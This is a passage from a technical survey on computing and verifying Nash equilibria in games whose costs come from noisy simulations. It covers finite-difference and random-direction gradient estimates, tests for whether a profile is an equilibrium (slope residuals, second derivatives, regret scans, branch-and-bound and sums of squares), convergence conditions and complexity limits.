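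The interval search by Shi, Xie and their co-authors avoids estimating L. It needs only e, and it computes the ratio

r(h) = |f(t + 4h) − 4f(t + h) + 3f(t)| / (8e).

The slope cancels in the numerator, leaving about 6h²φ″(t) plus noise. The noise contributes at most 1 to the ratio r. h is too small if r is below 1.5, because noise may dominate, and too large if r is above 6. The search multiplies or divides h by 4 until it has one value that is too small and one that is too large, then repeatedly tries the midpoint.

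For e = 10⁻⁶ and a second derivative of 1, and with the noise itself left out, the search proceeds as follows.

| Trial h | Ratio r | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0012 | 1.0 | too small |
| 0.0046 | 16 | too large |
| 0.0029 | 6.25 | slightly too large |
| 0.0020 | 3.1 | accepted |

This takes eight evaluations because some trials reuse earlier values and the last trial already gives the forward difference. For a player with two variables, a full search takes 15 evaluations instead of 3. The paper therefore suggests keeping the intervals from earlier steps and searching again only occasionally.

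In their tests on single-player problems, the search gave near-optimal steps on several difficult functions, including (exp(t) − 1)² at t = −8. An older rule by Moré and Wild, which requires less computation, often failed at the highest noise level, 0.1. The search may never finish if e is too low, and it may return too large a step if e is too high. Where the second derivative is close to zero, h keeps growing until the search reaches its limit on trials.

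Another option is to avoid finite differences by using a program such as NEWUOA, which fits a quadratic model to earlier cost values. Shi, Xuan and their co-authors compared NEWUOA with a standard descent method that uses finite differences. On 73 single-player problems without noise, forward differences usually needed fewer evaluations than NEWUOA. With noise, NEWUOA was more accurate and more efficient than forward differences. Central differences were the most accurate, but the test did not count the work of estimating the third derivatives. In a game, NEWUOA would lose part of its advantage, because the cost values it saves become outdated when the other players move.

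### Random directions

A random-direction method changes all the variables at once. It draws a vector u, usually from a normal distribution or uniformly from a sphere, and in the normal case estimates the gradient as

[f(x + hu) − f(x)] / h · u.

A gradient estimate from one random direction takes two evaluations for any number of variables n, compared with n + 1 for coordinate differences, but it is much less accurate. For a linear cost function whose gradient has length G, the average of N estimates with normally distributed directions has a root-mean-square error of G√((n + 1)/N). With eight variables, reducing the error to half the gradient's length takes 36 directions, whereas eight coordinate differences give the gradient exactly.

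Berahas and colleagues reach the same conclusion for smooth cost functions with bounded noise. Random directions need at least on the order of n samples to match the accuracy of finite differences, with larger constants. A method that uses one direction per step needs steps about n times smaller, and so about n times as many. *A Unified Zeroth-Order Optimization Framework via Oblivious Randomized Sketching* (2025) reports in its review of earlier work that, under current theory, the total number of samples still grows linearly with n for both approaches.

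Making the random directions perpendicular to each other improves the estimates but hardly changes the total. *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* (2026) analyses a method that uses s such directions per step. The number of steps is proportional to n/s and each step takes s + 1 evaluations, so the total is proportional to

(n/s)(s + 1) = n + n/s.

For eight variables, this is 16 with one direction per step and 9 with all eight. The choice of s does not affect the final accuracy either, because noise limits it. *Spherical-Design Oracles for Zeroth-Order Optimisation* (2026) proposes fixed, evenly arranged directions, which remove the random variation between estimates.

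At least one exception arises when the noise depends on the chosen variables. For this setting, *Zeroth-Order Gradient Estimators under Decision-Dependent Noise* (2025) proves that directions drawn from a sphere need fewer samples than coordinate differences. Extra evaluations in this setting are also better used on new directions than on repeated runs at the same points.

In games, random directions have the advantage that a single pair of runs gives every player an estimate from its own cost if all the players change their variables at once. Tatarenko and Hacker (2025), in *Learning Generalized Nash Equilibria in Non-Monotone Games with Quadratic Costs*, use four profiles per step for all the players together. If an equilibrium exists, their method converges to one, with an error that falls in proportion to 1/t after t steps. The proof requires quadratic costs that are convex in each player's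 own variables.

The disadvantage is that each player's estimate also picks up the effect of the others' changes. This error need not shrink near an equilibrium, because only each player's own slope has to be zero there. At the equilibrium of the two-firm market, each firm's cost rises by 16/3 for each unit the other firm adds. A simultaneous estimate with normal directions and a small h therefore has a standard deviation of about 5.3 around the true slope of zero. Reducing that to 0.01 would mean averaging about 280,000 directions. Coordinate differences avoid this error by changing one firm's output at a time, and they need only three evaluations to estimate both slopes.

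Coordinate differences also have convergence guarantees in some games. *Forgetting-Factor Regret for Online Zero-Sum Games* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses them to track an equilibrium that moves over time. Its bound separates the effect of that movement from the error in the slopes, and it shows that the method can still track the equilibrium if h shrinks to zero. This works for exact costs, but with a fixed noise level the term 2e/h would grow without limit. The games in the paper are convex for the minimising player and concave for the maximising one, so false stationary points cannot occur.

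### Measured costs in a differential game

Picheny and colleagues measured evaluation counts on the game of four players who steer a moving point, with the players' targets at the corners of a square. In one version, each player applies a constant push, described by two variables. In the other, the push changes linearly over time and takes four variables, so the game has 16 in total. They compare the fixed-point iteration, using finite differences, with two Bayesian methods that use a statistical model of the costs to choose each new run.

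| Variables in the game | Fixed-point evaluations | Bayesian evaluations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3,000–5,000 | 81–95 | about 32 to 62 |
| 16 | 5,000–7,000 | 196–232 | about 22 to 36 |

The ratios combine the most favourable and least favourable ends of the two ranges. The fixed-point counts are close to the forward-difference formula's predictions. With 10 inner steps and 30 rounds, the formula gives 3,600 evaluations for the smaller version and 5 × 10 × 4 × 30 = 6,000 for the larger one.

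The Bayesian evaluation counts depend heavily on how many initial evaluations the authors chose. Each run began with 80 evaluations in the smaller version and 160 in the larger one, before the method started selecting profiles. It then needed only 1 to 15 more in the smaller version and 36 to 72 more in the larger one. The Bayesian methods also choose among 83,521 prepared profiles, while the fixed-point iteration can return any profile in the players' ranges.

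All the runs ended at the same point, and the form of the costs explains why. Besides being convex in each player's own variables, which rules out false stationary points, they give the game a potential. If z is the final position of the moving point, the potential is

½|z|² + ½ Σ_i (size of player i's push)² − Σ_i (player i's target) · (player i's contribution to z).

Since z depends linearly on the variables, this function is strictly convex and has a single minimum. The game therefore has exactly one stationary point.

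The game is also easy because every cost is a quadratic function of all the variables. A quadratic function of 8 variables has 45 coefficients, and each run returns all four costs, so 45 well-chosen runs would determine the whole game. A program could then find the equilibrium by solving linear equations. Determining a game with 16 variables would take 153 runs. Both numbers are below the Bayesian counts, but a user would need to know in advance that the costs were quadratic to take advantage of this.

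In a nonconvex game, each start would require the number of evaluations counted for the fixed-point method. At a success rate of 0.6, four starts are needed, which would take 12,000 to 20,000 evaluations in total at the rate measured for 8 variables.

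## How to test whether the point found is an equilibrium

When a program stops, the user has to check whether any player could lower its cost by changing only its own variables. Checking the players' slopes takes the least computation, checking their second derivatives takes a little more, and searching each player's whole range takes the most. The corner (10, 15) of Parr's problem, where two of the five runs by Picheny and colleagues apparently ended, passes both derivative tests, even though player 1 could lower its cost by more than 140 by moving away from it.

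### Slopes

Away from the bounds, the length of the game gradient should be close to zero. At a bound the slope need not vanish, so the program should compute, for each variable,

r = x − clip(x − s),

where s is the slope of the player's cost in that variable and clip moves any value outside the range to the nearest limit. The residual r is zero for every variable exactly when the profile is stationary. At the corner, player 1's slope is −18.6, so x − s is 28.6, which clip moves back to 10, and r is zero. Player 2's residual is zero for the same reason. Estimating both slopes takes three evaluations, one at the corner and one after a small decrease in each variable.

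Without the clipping, the game gradient at the corner has length 18.6, so the test rejects it. But the test also rejects the true equilibrium at (−3.786, 15), where player 2 is at its upper limit and has a slope of about −1.1.

A residual of zero shows only that the profile is stationary. *NashOpt* (2025) describes a Python library that solves all the players' first-order conditions together. When the assumptions that link those conditions to equilibria fail, the paper treats the method as a heuristic whose solutions are not guaranteed to be equilibria.

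### Second derivatives

Bueno and colleagues warn that solvers of the first-order equations may find maxima or saddle points as often as minima. Checking the second derivatives of each player's objective with respect to that player's own variables can detect most of the maxima and saddle points. For a player with several variables, a program can attempt a Cholesky factorisation of the matrix of these derivatives. This writes the matrix as a triangular matrix times its transpose, and succeeds only if the matrix is positive definite.

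With finite differences, the estimate for one variable is

[f(t + h) − 2f(t) + f(t − h)] / h².

If each cost value is off by up to e, this estimate can be off by up to 4e/h². For e = 10⁻⁶, the error can reach 1 at h = 0.002, the step that suited forward differences. At h = 0.05, it can reach only 0.0016, plus a small error from the curve's shape.

The sign of the second derivative may not matter at a bound. Player 2's second derivative is about −0.055 at the corner and −0.046 at the true equilibrium. At both points, Player 2's cost falls towards the bound at a nonzero rate, which is enough to make the bound a local minimum. A program that required positive second derivatives everywhere would reject the true equilibrium.

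Two recent papers on control problems handle bounds and other constraints by counting eigenvalues: *Inertia-Corrected Newton Method For Generalized Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games* (2026) and *Game-Theoretic Control with Constrained Potential Surgery* (2026). For each player, the program borders the matrix of second derivatives with the gradients of the constraints that hold with equality. The bordered matrix should have one positive eigenvalue per variable, one negative eigenvalue per such constraint, and none equal to zero. For player 2 at the corner, its rows are

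(−0.055, 1) and (1, 0).

The determinant is −1, so one eigenvalue is positive and the other is negative, as the test requires. The determinant is −1 for any curvature, so player 1 also passes. The test assumes that the slope at the bound is not zero.

*Game-Theoretic Control with Constrained Potential Surgery* presents the check as a way to confirm that a point is a true equilibrium. In a nonconvex game, the check shows only that each player is at a strict local minimum, and the corner meets that condition.

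### The sum of regrets

The remaining test uses the players' regrets, which add up to

V(x) = Σ_i [ f_i(x) − min_t f_i(t, x_−i) ],

where t runs over player i's whole range. This is the largest value of the function Ψ(x, y) from the relaxation method, taken over all alternatives y. Many papers call V itself the Nikaido–Isoda function, among them Raghunathan, Cherian and Jha (2019), in *Game Theoretic Optimization via Gradient-based Nikaido-Isoda Function*.

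Since no regret is negative, the sum is zero only if every player's regret is zero. So V is zero exactly at the Nash equilibria, whether or not the costs are convex.

A computed profile rarely has a regret of exactly zero, so users work with a tolerance. At an ε-equilibrium, no player can lower its objective by more than ε by changing its own variables. *Approximating Nash Equilibria for Black-Box Games* (Al-Dujaili, Hemberg and O'Reilly, 2018) defines the regret of a profile as the largest regret of any player. Every profile is therefore an ε-equilibrium with ε equal to its regret. At the corner this regret is about 142.3, and V, which also includes player 2's regret, is about 144.9.

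The tolerance ε is in units of cost, and whether it is small depends on the game. In the pursuit game on the interval from 0 to 1, which has no pure equilibrium, the two regrets always add up to the larger of x₂² and (1 − x₂)². Their sum V is never below 1/4, so at least one player always has a regret of 1/8 or more. With ε = 0.125 the game has approximate equilibria, for instance at x₁ ≈ 0.854 and x₂ = 0.5, but with ε = 0.1 it has none.

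To avoid the global minimisations that V requires, Raghunathan and his co-authors replace each minimum with the cost after a single gradient step:

V_η(x) = Σ_i [ f_i(x) − f_i(x_i − η s_i, x_−i) ],

where s_i is player i's slope and η is a small step size. They prove that each term lies between (η/2)|s_i|² and (3η/2)|s_i|². V_η is therefore zero exactly when all the slopes are zero, so it contains no more information about equilibria than the game gradient does. The three stationary points of the Rosenbrock game show the difference.

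| Profile | V | V_η |
|---|---|---|
| x ≈ −0.995, y = 1 | 3.99 | 0 |
| x ≈ −0.005, y = 1 | 101 | 0 |
| x = 1, y = 1 | 0 | 0 |

Raghunathan and colleagues state this limit, and prove that the zeros of V_η are the equilibria when each player's cost is convex. They also propose finding solutions by gradient descent on V_η. This makes stationary points stable, including x ≈ −0.005 in the Rosenbrock game, where player 1's cost is at its maximum. Ordinary gradient play moves away from that point.

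### Scanning each player's range

A crude search is enough for the corner of Parr's problem. It varies x₁ from −5 to 10 in steps of 0.5 with x₂ fixed at 15, then varies x₂ from 0 to 15 in steps of 0.5 with x₁ fixed at 10. This takes 31 evaluations per player and 62 in all, or 61 if the program reuses the corner, which is on both lines.

Player 1's cost falls from 145.9 to about 4.0 at x₁ = −4, and Player 2's falls from −11.54 to −14.18 at x₂ = 1. The reductions found by the scans total 144.5, almost all of the exact total of 144.9. Each run took 200 to 1,000 evaluations, so scanning would have increased the number of evaluations by 6% to 31%.

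The program can stop as soon as it finds a change in one player's choice that lowers that player's cost, because this shows that the point is not an equilibrium. At the corner, any x₁ below about 2.2 lowers player 1's cost. These values make up 48% of the range of x₁, so five values drawn at random from the range would include at least one of them with a probability of about 96%. If the computed costs contain errors of up to e, a reduction is certain to be real only if it exceeds 2e.

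If a player has even one better choice, the profile is not an equilibrium, no matter how the user found that choice. Finding no better choice is much weaker evidence that the profile is an equilibrium, because the search may have missed one. Suppose a user tests the false point x ≈ −0.995 of the Rosenbrock game by trying 11 values for player 1, from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.4. All 11 give player 1 a higher cost than the current 3.99. Even the values nearest the equilibrium, 0.8 and 1.2, give costs of 13.0 and 19.4. The better choices lie between those two values in an interval only 0.2 wide, so the scan misses them.

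A bound on the slope turns a scan into a proof. If a player's cost never changes faster than K per unit and the values are a distance s apart, no point is farther than s/2 from a tested value. Hence

lowest cost ≥ lowest cost found − Ks/2.

At the true equilibrium of Parr's problem, player 1's cost is 3.6, and the 31-value scan finds nothing below 4.0. With x₂ = 15, the formula for player 1's cost gives K ≈ 35.2, so the true minimum could be up to 8.8 below the lowest value found. That lower bound is negative, so it adds nothing to the fact that player 1's cost cannot be negative. The scan would need about 2,600 values to show that player 1's regret is at most 0.1.

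Player 2 needs no scan at that profile. Its slope is negative over its whole range when x₁ = −3.786, so its best response is its upper limit.

### How the work grows

The number of evaluations in a scan depends mainly on how many variables each player has. With 31 values per variable, scanning one player with n variables takes 31ⁿ evaluations, and scanning four such players takes four times as many.

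| Variables per player | One player | Four players |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 124 |
| 2 | 961 | 3,844 |
| 3 | 29,791 | 119,164 |
| 4 | 923,521 | 3,694,084 |

In the smaller version of the game where four players steer a moving point, each player has two variables. Scanning one player's two variables at a time, with the other players held at the candidate point, would take about as many evaluations for all four players as the 3,000 to 5,000 that the fixed-point iteration used. A grid over all eight variables at once would take about 850 billion. With four variables per player, even the separate scans would take too many evaluations for a model that is slow to run.

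Running local descent from several starting points for one player, with the others held fixed, usually takes less computation than searching a fine grid. The user can keep the lowest cost found, because only one player's cost is involved. As with the grid, failing to find an improvement does not prove that none exists unless the user knows how the cost behaves between the points tried.

### Certified searches

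When the costs are available as formulas, a program can often bound them over a whole region. Kirst, Schwarze and Stein (2022), in *A branch-and-bound algorithm for non-convex Nash equilibrium problems*, use such bounds to search for all the equilibria of a game in which each variable has a lower and an upper limit:

1. Start with one box that contains every profile, and split it into smaller boxes.
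2. For each box and each player, pick a promising alternative choice for that player.
3. Discard the box if the player's highest possible cost with the alternative is below its lowest possible cost inside the box.
4. Keep splitting the boxes that remain.

In the box around the corner where x₁ is between 9.5 and 10 and x₂ is between 14.5 and 15, player 1's cost is at least 134. If player 1 switches to x₁ = −4, its cost is at most about 4.05 for any x₂ in the box. The program can therefore discard the whole box, which rules out infinitely many profiles at once.

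The algorithm also marks boxes in which every profile is an ε-equilibrium. If no boxes remain, the game has no ε-equilibrium. In the pursuit game with ε = 0.1, for example, the algorithm would eventually have no boxes left.

The published examples are small. For a game with two variables and five equilibria, the program took 121,520 iterations with ε = 0.05. It certified six boxes, at least one near each equilibrium, and left 64,194 undecided. For a game with three variables and ε = 0.01, it certified five boxes and left 4,377 undecided. All of these lay around two profiles.

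Kirst and colleagues describe the program as a proof of concept, written in Python with simple bounds, and expect large gains from a better implementation. Their convergence proof does not require convex costs, but their examples hardly test the nonconvex case. In the first two, each player's cost is convex in that player's own variables. They call the third example nonconvex, but the printed formulas for both players' costs are also convex in each player's own variables.

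*Branch-and-Cut for Mixed-Integer Nash Equilibrium Problems* (2025) gives a related method for games in which some variables must be whole numbers, and *Spatial Branch-and-Bound for Computing Multiplayer Nash Equilibrium* (2025) gives one for games with finitely many choices.

If the costs and constraints are polynomials, algebra can replace the boxes. Nie and Tang (2020), in *Nash Equilibrium Problems of Polynomials*, first find a profile that satisfies every player's first-order conditions. They then minimise each player's cost globally with the others fixed. If no player can improve, the profile is an equilibrium. If some player can, its better choice v gives an inequality that every equilibrium must satisfy:

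f_i(v, x_−i) ≥ f_i(x).

The program adds this inequality to the conditions and looks for another candidate. Each round removes at least one stationary point that is not an equilibrium, so if there are finitely many such points, the method ends with an equilibrium or a proof that none exists. This result also requires a regularity condition on the constraints.

The global minimisations rely on sums of squares. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares cannot be negative, and a computer can search for such a sum by solving convex problems. In the Rosenbrock game the sum is already visible:

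f(x, 1) = (1 − x)² + [10(1 − x²)]².

This sum proves, with no search at all, that player 1 cannot improve on its cost of zero at x = 1.

Suppose instead that the first candidate is x ≈ −0.995. The global minimisation gives v = 1, and the new inequality is f(1, y) ≥ f(x, y). At y = 1 the left side is zero, so the inequality holds only at x = 1, and it alone removes both false stationary points.

Nie and Tang illustrate their method with a game in which two players each choose a point in a disc, and they report that the game has exactly three equilibria. *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) applies the approach to games in which players forget what they knew earlier.

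Neither approach works directly on a simulation that returns only costs. The user needs a reliable bound on how fast each player's cost can change, or must accept a search that does not certify its result.

### An applied case: firms setting prices

Economists compute price equilibria to predict the effects of mergers, new products and regulations. *Fixed-Point Approaches to Computing Bertrand-Nash Equilibrium Prices Under Mixed Logit Demand* (Morrow and Skerlos, 2010) studies markets where each firm sets the prices of its own products to maximise profit. In a mixed-logit model, each customer buys the product they value most. That value includes a random part, and tastes vary across the population.

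One test is to stop the computation only when the largest derivative of any firm's profit with respect to its own prices is below a tolerance such as 10⁻⁶. Unrealistically high prices can pass this test, because when almost nobody buys a product, raising its price further hardly changes the firm's profit.

Suppose a single firm sells a product that costs nothing to make, and a customer buys it at price p with probability 1/(1 + e^(p − 5)). The best price is about 3.93, with a profit of 2.93 per customer. At p = 25 the profit is almost zero, but the slope of the profit function is about −5 × 10⁻⁸, well within the tolerance.

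Morrow and Skerlos avoid these false solutions by rewriting the first-order condition as an equation for the markup, the difference between price and unit cost. In the example, this equation sets the price equal to 1 plus the profit per customer. At p = 25 the two sides differ by 24, so a solver would not stop there. They also require the profit derivatives to be small when the solver stops, because a small error in the markup equation does not guarantee this. A program should therefore check both the error in the markup equation and the profit derivatives.

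After the solver stops, they use Cholesky factorisation to test the second derivatives of each firm's profit, a check they call "vitally important". In the example, the second derivative of profit at p = 25 is positive, so profit is not even at a local maximum there. But the value is only about 5 × 10⁻⁸, so rounding or simulation error could give it the wrong sign.

The check establishes a local equilibrium. Morrow and Skerlos say they have no convenient condition to show that each firm's profit is at its global maximum. A full scan is impractical for a firm with ten products, since 31 values per price would give about 8 × 10¹⁴ combinations. An analyst could still try 31 values for one price at a time, in 310 evaluations, or scale all the firm's prices together. Either search could refute the computed equilibrium but could not confirm it.

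### What to report

A reader can judge a computed equilibrium only if the report includes:

- the players' costs, with their units, and the range of every variable;
- the solver, the starting points and the end point of every run, including runs that failed;
- the largest slope residual, with the finite-difference step and the error in the costs;
- the result of the second-derivative test for each player, including how it treats bounds;
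- the largest saving found for each player, the choice that achieves it, and the range and number of values searched;
- any proof that no larger saving exists, with the tolerance ε.

These results also determine what to call the profile. It is a stationary point if it passes only the slope test, and a local equilibrium if it also passes the second-derivative test. If an uncertified search found no better choice, that can be reported too, but only a proven bound on every player's regret justifies the name "ε-equilibrium". For (−3.786, 15) in Parr's problem, the sign of player 2's slope and a scan of about 2,600 values for player 1 would justify that name with ε = 0.1.

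## When gradient methods can be trusted, and what no efficient method can promise

Scanning every player's range can expose a false equilibrium, but the work grows too fast once each player has several variables. Scanning is unnecessary if we know before the run that any point with a zero game gradient is an equilibrium. This is true when each player's objective is convex in that player's own variables, and also under a weaker condition.

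### A condition weaker than convexity

Chao and Etesami call it the n-sided Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, after two mathematicians who published the single-player version in 1963. Let s_i be the derivative of player i's cost in its own variables, which have no limits here. The condition holds if there is a number μ > 0 such that, for every player at every profile,

|s_i|² ≥ 2μ · (player i's regret).

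A cost may then curve downwards in places, but it can level off only at its lowest value.

Under this condition, every stationary point is an equilibrium. At a stationary point s_i = 0, so the condition gives 0 ≥ 2μ · regret. Since μ is positive and regret is never negative, every player's regret is zero.

For a nonconvex example, let h(t) = t² + 3 sin² t and give the two players the costs h(x₁ − x₂/2) and h(x₂ − x₁/2). The second derivative of h is 2 + 6 cos 2t, which falls as low as −4, but the slope of h is zero only at t = 0. Elsewhere, the squared slope divided by 2h(t) is at least about 0.175, so the condition holds with μ = 0.17. The only stationary point is (0, 0), and it is a Nash equilibrium.

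If the user knows μ, the condition also implies that a player with slope s_i has regret of at most |s_i|²/(2μ). In this game, a slope known to be below 0.002 means a regret of at most about 0.000012, which certifies an ε-equilibrium without a scan.

The condition does not make the equilibrium unique. In one of Chao and Etesami's examples, both players have the cost

(x₁ − 1)²(x₂ + 1)² + (x₁ + 1)²(x₂ − 1)².

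Player 1's best response is 2x₂/(1 + x₂²), and player 2's has the same form, so the equilibria are (1, 1), (−1, −1) and (0, 0). Each player's cost is 0 at the first two and 2 at the origin. This cost is convex in each player's own variable, so the older theory covers this game. Linear-quadratic games are a better test because their costs are not convex. Chao and Etesami prove that these games satisfy the condition when the players' gains stay bounded and the random starting state varies in every direction.

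### Checking the condition

The Rosenbrock game does not satisfy the condition for any positive μ, because at x ≈ −0.995 player 1's slope is zero but its regret is 3.99.

If a run stops at a bound, checking the inequality only at that point can mislead. At the corner (10, 15) of Parr's problem, player 1's slope is −18.6 and regret is 142.3, which satisfies the inequality for any μ up to about 1.2. The inequality fails at the peak near x₁ = 6.23, where the slope is zero but the regret is about 209. The two-line proof covers only stationary points where the slopes are zero, so bounded ranges need a different version of the condition.

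Confirming the condition requires knowing the formulas. If each player's second derivatives in its own variables stay above some μ > 0, the condition holds with that μ. Otherwise the user has to find a proof for the particular family of games, as Chao and Etesami did for linear-quadratic ones. Sampling can only refute the condition, and each sample requires computing the player's regret, which takes a global minimisation. For a model that returns only costs, it is usually less work to test directly whether the final profile is an equilibrium.

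### From stationary points to convergence

Gradient play can still diverge from every equilibrium of a game that satisfies the condition. For example, the costs x² + 3xy and y² + 3xy satisfy it with μ = 2, but their only equilibrium, (0, 0), repels gradient steps.

Chao and Etesami therefore add a second requirement. If all the players move down their own slopes, the total regret V must also fall, at a rate of at least (1 − κ) times the sum of the squared slopes, for some κ < 1. They then prove that a simple method converges at a linear rate. Each step moves one randomly chosen player a little way down its slope, which shrinks the expected value of V by a constant factor.

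The game built from h meets this requirement. If a and b are the two players' slopes, V falls at the rate a² + b² − ab, which is always at least (a² + b²)/2. By contrast, in the game with costs x² + 3xy and y² + 3xy, a gradient step of size 0.1 from (1, −1) raises V from 0.5 to 0.605.

For games like that one, Chao and Etesami propose an adaptive method. It corrects each player's slope using the derivatives of all the players' costs, at both the current profile and the players' best responses. At (1, −1), player 1's slope is −1, so plain descent raises x, away from the equilibrium. The corrected slope, calculated from their formulas, is +1, so descent lowers x towards 0. Player 2's slope also changes sign.

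The theorem for the adaptive method distinguishes three cases, which the method checks at each step. In two of them, the expected total regret shrinks by a constant factor. In the third, it does not rise, and under an extra assumption it falls at a slower, polynomial rate. In a test game whose equilibrium repels plain descent, the adaptive method converged at a linear rate from every starting point shown.

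The correction requires the players' best responses, which the method approximates by running descent for each player. This is safe because the condition rules out false minima. Suppose there are two players, the slopes change at a rate of at most 10μ, and the squared error of the correction should stay below a tenth of the squared slopes. The paper's bound then requires 73 inner steps per player. If each player has one variable and the method uses forward differences, that takes about 290 function evaluations before it first updates either player's strategy.

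### Corrections that reduce cycling

The best-known modified gradient methods address cycling. Extragradient, optimistic and symplectic steps damp the rotation that arises when players respond to each other, but they leave the set of stationary points unchanged.

For the symplectic method this follows from its formula. Vater and colleagues write the step as

z_new = z − η(I − τA)F,

where τ is a positive constant and A is the antisymmetric part of the game Jacobian, half the difference between the Jacobian and its transpose. Suppose the step is zero, so that F = τAF. Multiplying both sides by F gives |F|² = τ F·AF. For an antisymmetric matrix the right side is always zero, so F must be zero as well.

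The optimistic method has a fixed point only where the current and previous profiles agree and F is zero. With a step size below 1/L, where L bounds how fast F changes, an extragradient step leaves the current profile unchanged only if that profile is stationary. With a larger step size, the profile could also stay unchanged because the trial point is stationary, even if the profile itself is not.

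The corrections can even speed up convergence to a point that is not an equilibrium. The table compares two games. In the first, the costs are xy and −xy, and (0, 0) is an equilibrium, but gradient play spirals away from it. In the second, the costs are 1.5x₁² + 2x₁x₂ and −0.5x₂² − 3x₁x₂, and (0, 0) is not an equilibrium because, when x₁ = 0, player 2's cost is highest at x₂ = 0. Each entry, calculated from the formulas, is the factor by which one step multiplies the distance to (0, 0) in the long run.

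| Method | True equilibrium, η = 0.5 | False point, η = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient play | 1.12 | 0.85 |
| Optimistic | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Extragradient | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Symplectic, τ = 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.79 |

All three corrections fix the failure in the first game, but in the second they reach the false point faster than gradient play does. They also don't help when an equilibrium repels gradient steps because the players' interests reinforce each other. Vater and colleagues point out that in the game with costs x² + 3xy and y² + 3xy, the matrix A is zero, so the symplectic method is identical to gradient play and also diverges.

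### Making false points repel

A method has to use the players' own second derivatives to avoid points where a player does its worst. Gupta, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Second-Order Algorithms for Finding Local Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Games*, develop such a method for two players with opposite costs. They know of only two earlier methods that avoid these points, local symplectic surgery and curvature exploitation, and neither came with a convergence rate.

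Write J for the game Jacobian and Jᵀ for its transpose. In continuous time, and leaving out a term that keeps the matrix invertible, the profile z moves at the rate

−[JᵀJ(J + Jᵀ)]⁻¹ JᵀF.

Near a stationary point F is approximately Jd, where d is the displacement from that point. Substituting this makes the factor JᵀJ cancel:

[JᵀJ(J + Jᵀ)]⁻¹ JᵀJd = (J + Jᵀ)⁻¹d.

In a zero-sum game, the off-diagonal blocks of J cancel in J + Jᵀ, leaving twice each player's matrix of second derivatives in its own variables. The displacement therefore shrinks in every direction if each player's cost curves upwards in its own variables, and grows in some direction if a player's cost curves downwards. If none of these matrices is singular, the points that attract the method are exactly the strict local equilibria. The eigenvalues are real, so the profile does not spiral.

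Mazumdar and colleagues' zero-sum example shows the effect. Gradient play converges to (0, 0), where player 2's choice is the worst available. Player 1 minimises 1.5x₁² + 3x₁x₂ + 0.5x₂², so J + Jᵀ has the diagonal entries 6 and −2. The discrete version adds a constant to curvatures of the right sign so that steps do not overshoot. With a constant of 1 and a step size of 1, each step multiplies x₁ by 6/7 and x₂ by 1.5. Starting from (0.1, 0.1), x₂ exceeds 1 after six steps. The run does not converge, because this game has no local equilibrium.

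Each step needs all the second derivatives and the solution of a linear system. With eight variables in total, estimating the second derivatives by forward differences takes 45 evaluations, compared with 9 for the game gradient. Gupta and colleagues reduce the number of steps with a variant that behaves like a Gauss–Newton method, an equation solver, until it gets close to a stationary point. They also give a version for convex constraints.

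The guarantee covers only local equilibria. If player 1 has the cost f(x, 1) − (y − 1)², where f is Rosenbrock's function, and player 2 has its negative, then both players' costs curve upwards in their own variables at x ≈ −0.995 and y = 1. The method is therefore attracted to that point, where player 1's regret is again 3.99. Convergence there is also slow, because the rate is inversely proportional to the curvature, which is about 790 for player 1. A step of size 1 reduces the remaining distance in x by only about 0.06%.

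The same game violates one of the paper's assumptions, that JᵀF is zero only where F is zero. At x ≈ ±0.58 and y = 1, player 1's second derivative is zero but the first derivative is not, so JᵀF is zero there even though F is not. This does not affect behavior near the stationary points, but it means the theory does not cover the whole range.

### Why an efficient general method is unlikely

All these guarantees depend on some special structure. Results in complexity theory suggest that no efficient method can guarantee finding even an approximate stationary point without it.

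*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) considers zero-sum games in which each player chooses d numbers between 0 and 1. It proves that it is PPAD-hard to find a profile where neither player can gain more than ε to first order, even though such a profile always exists.

PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, defined through the following puzzle. A short program describes a network of 2^N points, each with at most one arrow in and at most one arrow out. The solver is given one point with an arrow out and none in. The path from that point must stop somewhere, so the network has at least one other endpoint, and the task is to find one. Following the arrows works, but with N = 100 the path can have about 10³⁰ steps.

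A problem is PPAD-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would solve this puzzle efficiently for every such program. The same algorithm would also efficiently find equilibria of finite two-player games, for which decades of research have produced no efficient general method. Unless P = PPAD, Bernasconi and Castiglioni's theorem therefore rules out any algorithm whose running time is polynomial in d and 1/ε.

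The corresponding task is easy for a single player. If L bounds the curvature, a descent step of size 1/L lowers the cost by at least |slope|²/(2L), which is more than ε²/(2L) while the slope is longer than ε. If the cost can fall by at most D in total, the slope therefore reaches length ε or less within 2LD/ε² steps. A similar argument works when the variables are bounded. In a game, one player's progress can undo the other's, so no single cost is sure to fall at every step.

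Older constructions make one player imitate the other, which was an obstacle for the proof because in a zero-sum game the other player would then move away. Bernasconi and Castiglioni instead encode each signal of a logic circuit by whether the two players' variables are far apart or close together. A stationary point solves a hard circuit problem if the signals are consistent, and another hard problem built into the payoffs if they are not.

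The problem stays hard even when the formulas are simple. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) proves PPAD-hardness for quadratic costs in which no variable is squared and each variable appears in at most three terms. Potential games are easier, because one function measures every player's progress. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues, 2026) notes that finding an approximate mixed-strategy equilibrium in these games is complete for CLS, a smaller class inside PPAD.

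Soleymani and colleagues explain the missing measure of progress without appealing to limits on computing power. In their quadratic game, the stationary points include a loop. If a continuous update rule leaves every stationary point in place, no continuous measure can be zero exactly at those points and fall at every step elsewhere. This remains true after small changes to the costs.

### Methods that always arrive

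A method can be guaranteed to reach a stationary point without being efficient. *STay-ON-the-Ridge* (Daskalakis, Golowich and colleagues, 2023) describes such a method for zero-sum games on a box, and Kosohorská and colleagues extended it to games with more players and general costs. The method starts at the lower corner of the box and handles the variables one at a time. Once a variable meets the stationarity condition, the method follows a curve along which that variable still meets it, until the next variable does too. If the curve reaches a side of the box, the method may have to return to an earlier variable.

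Its convergence proof uses the same path structure that defines PPAD. Each point where the method begins work on a variable has at most one predecessor and one successor, and the starting corner has no predecessor. The path can therefore never return to an earlier point, and it must end at a stationary point. The proof does not show that the path is short.

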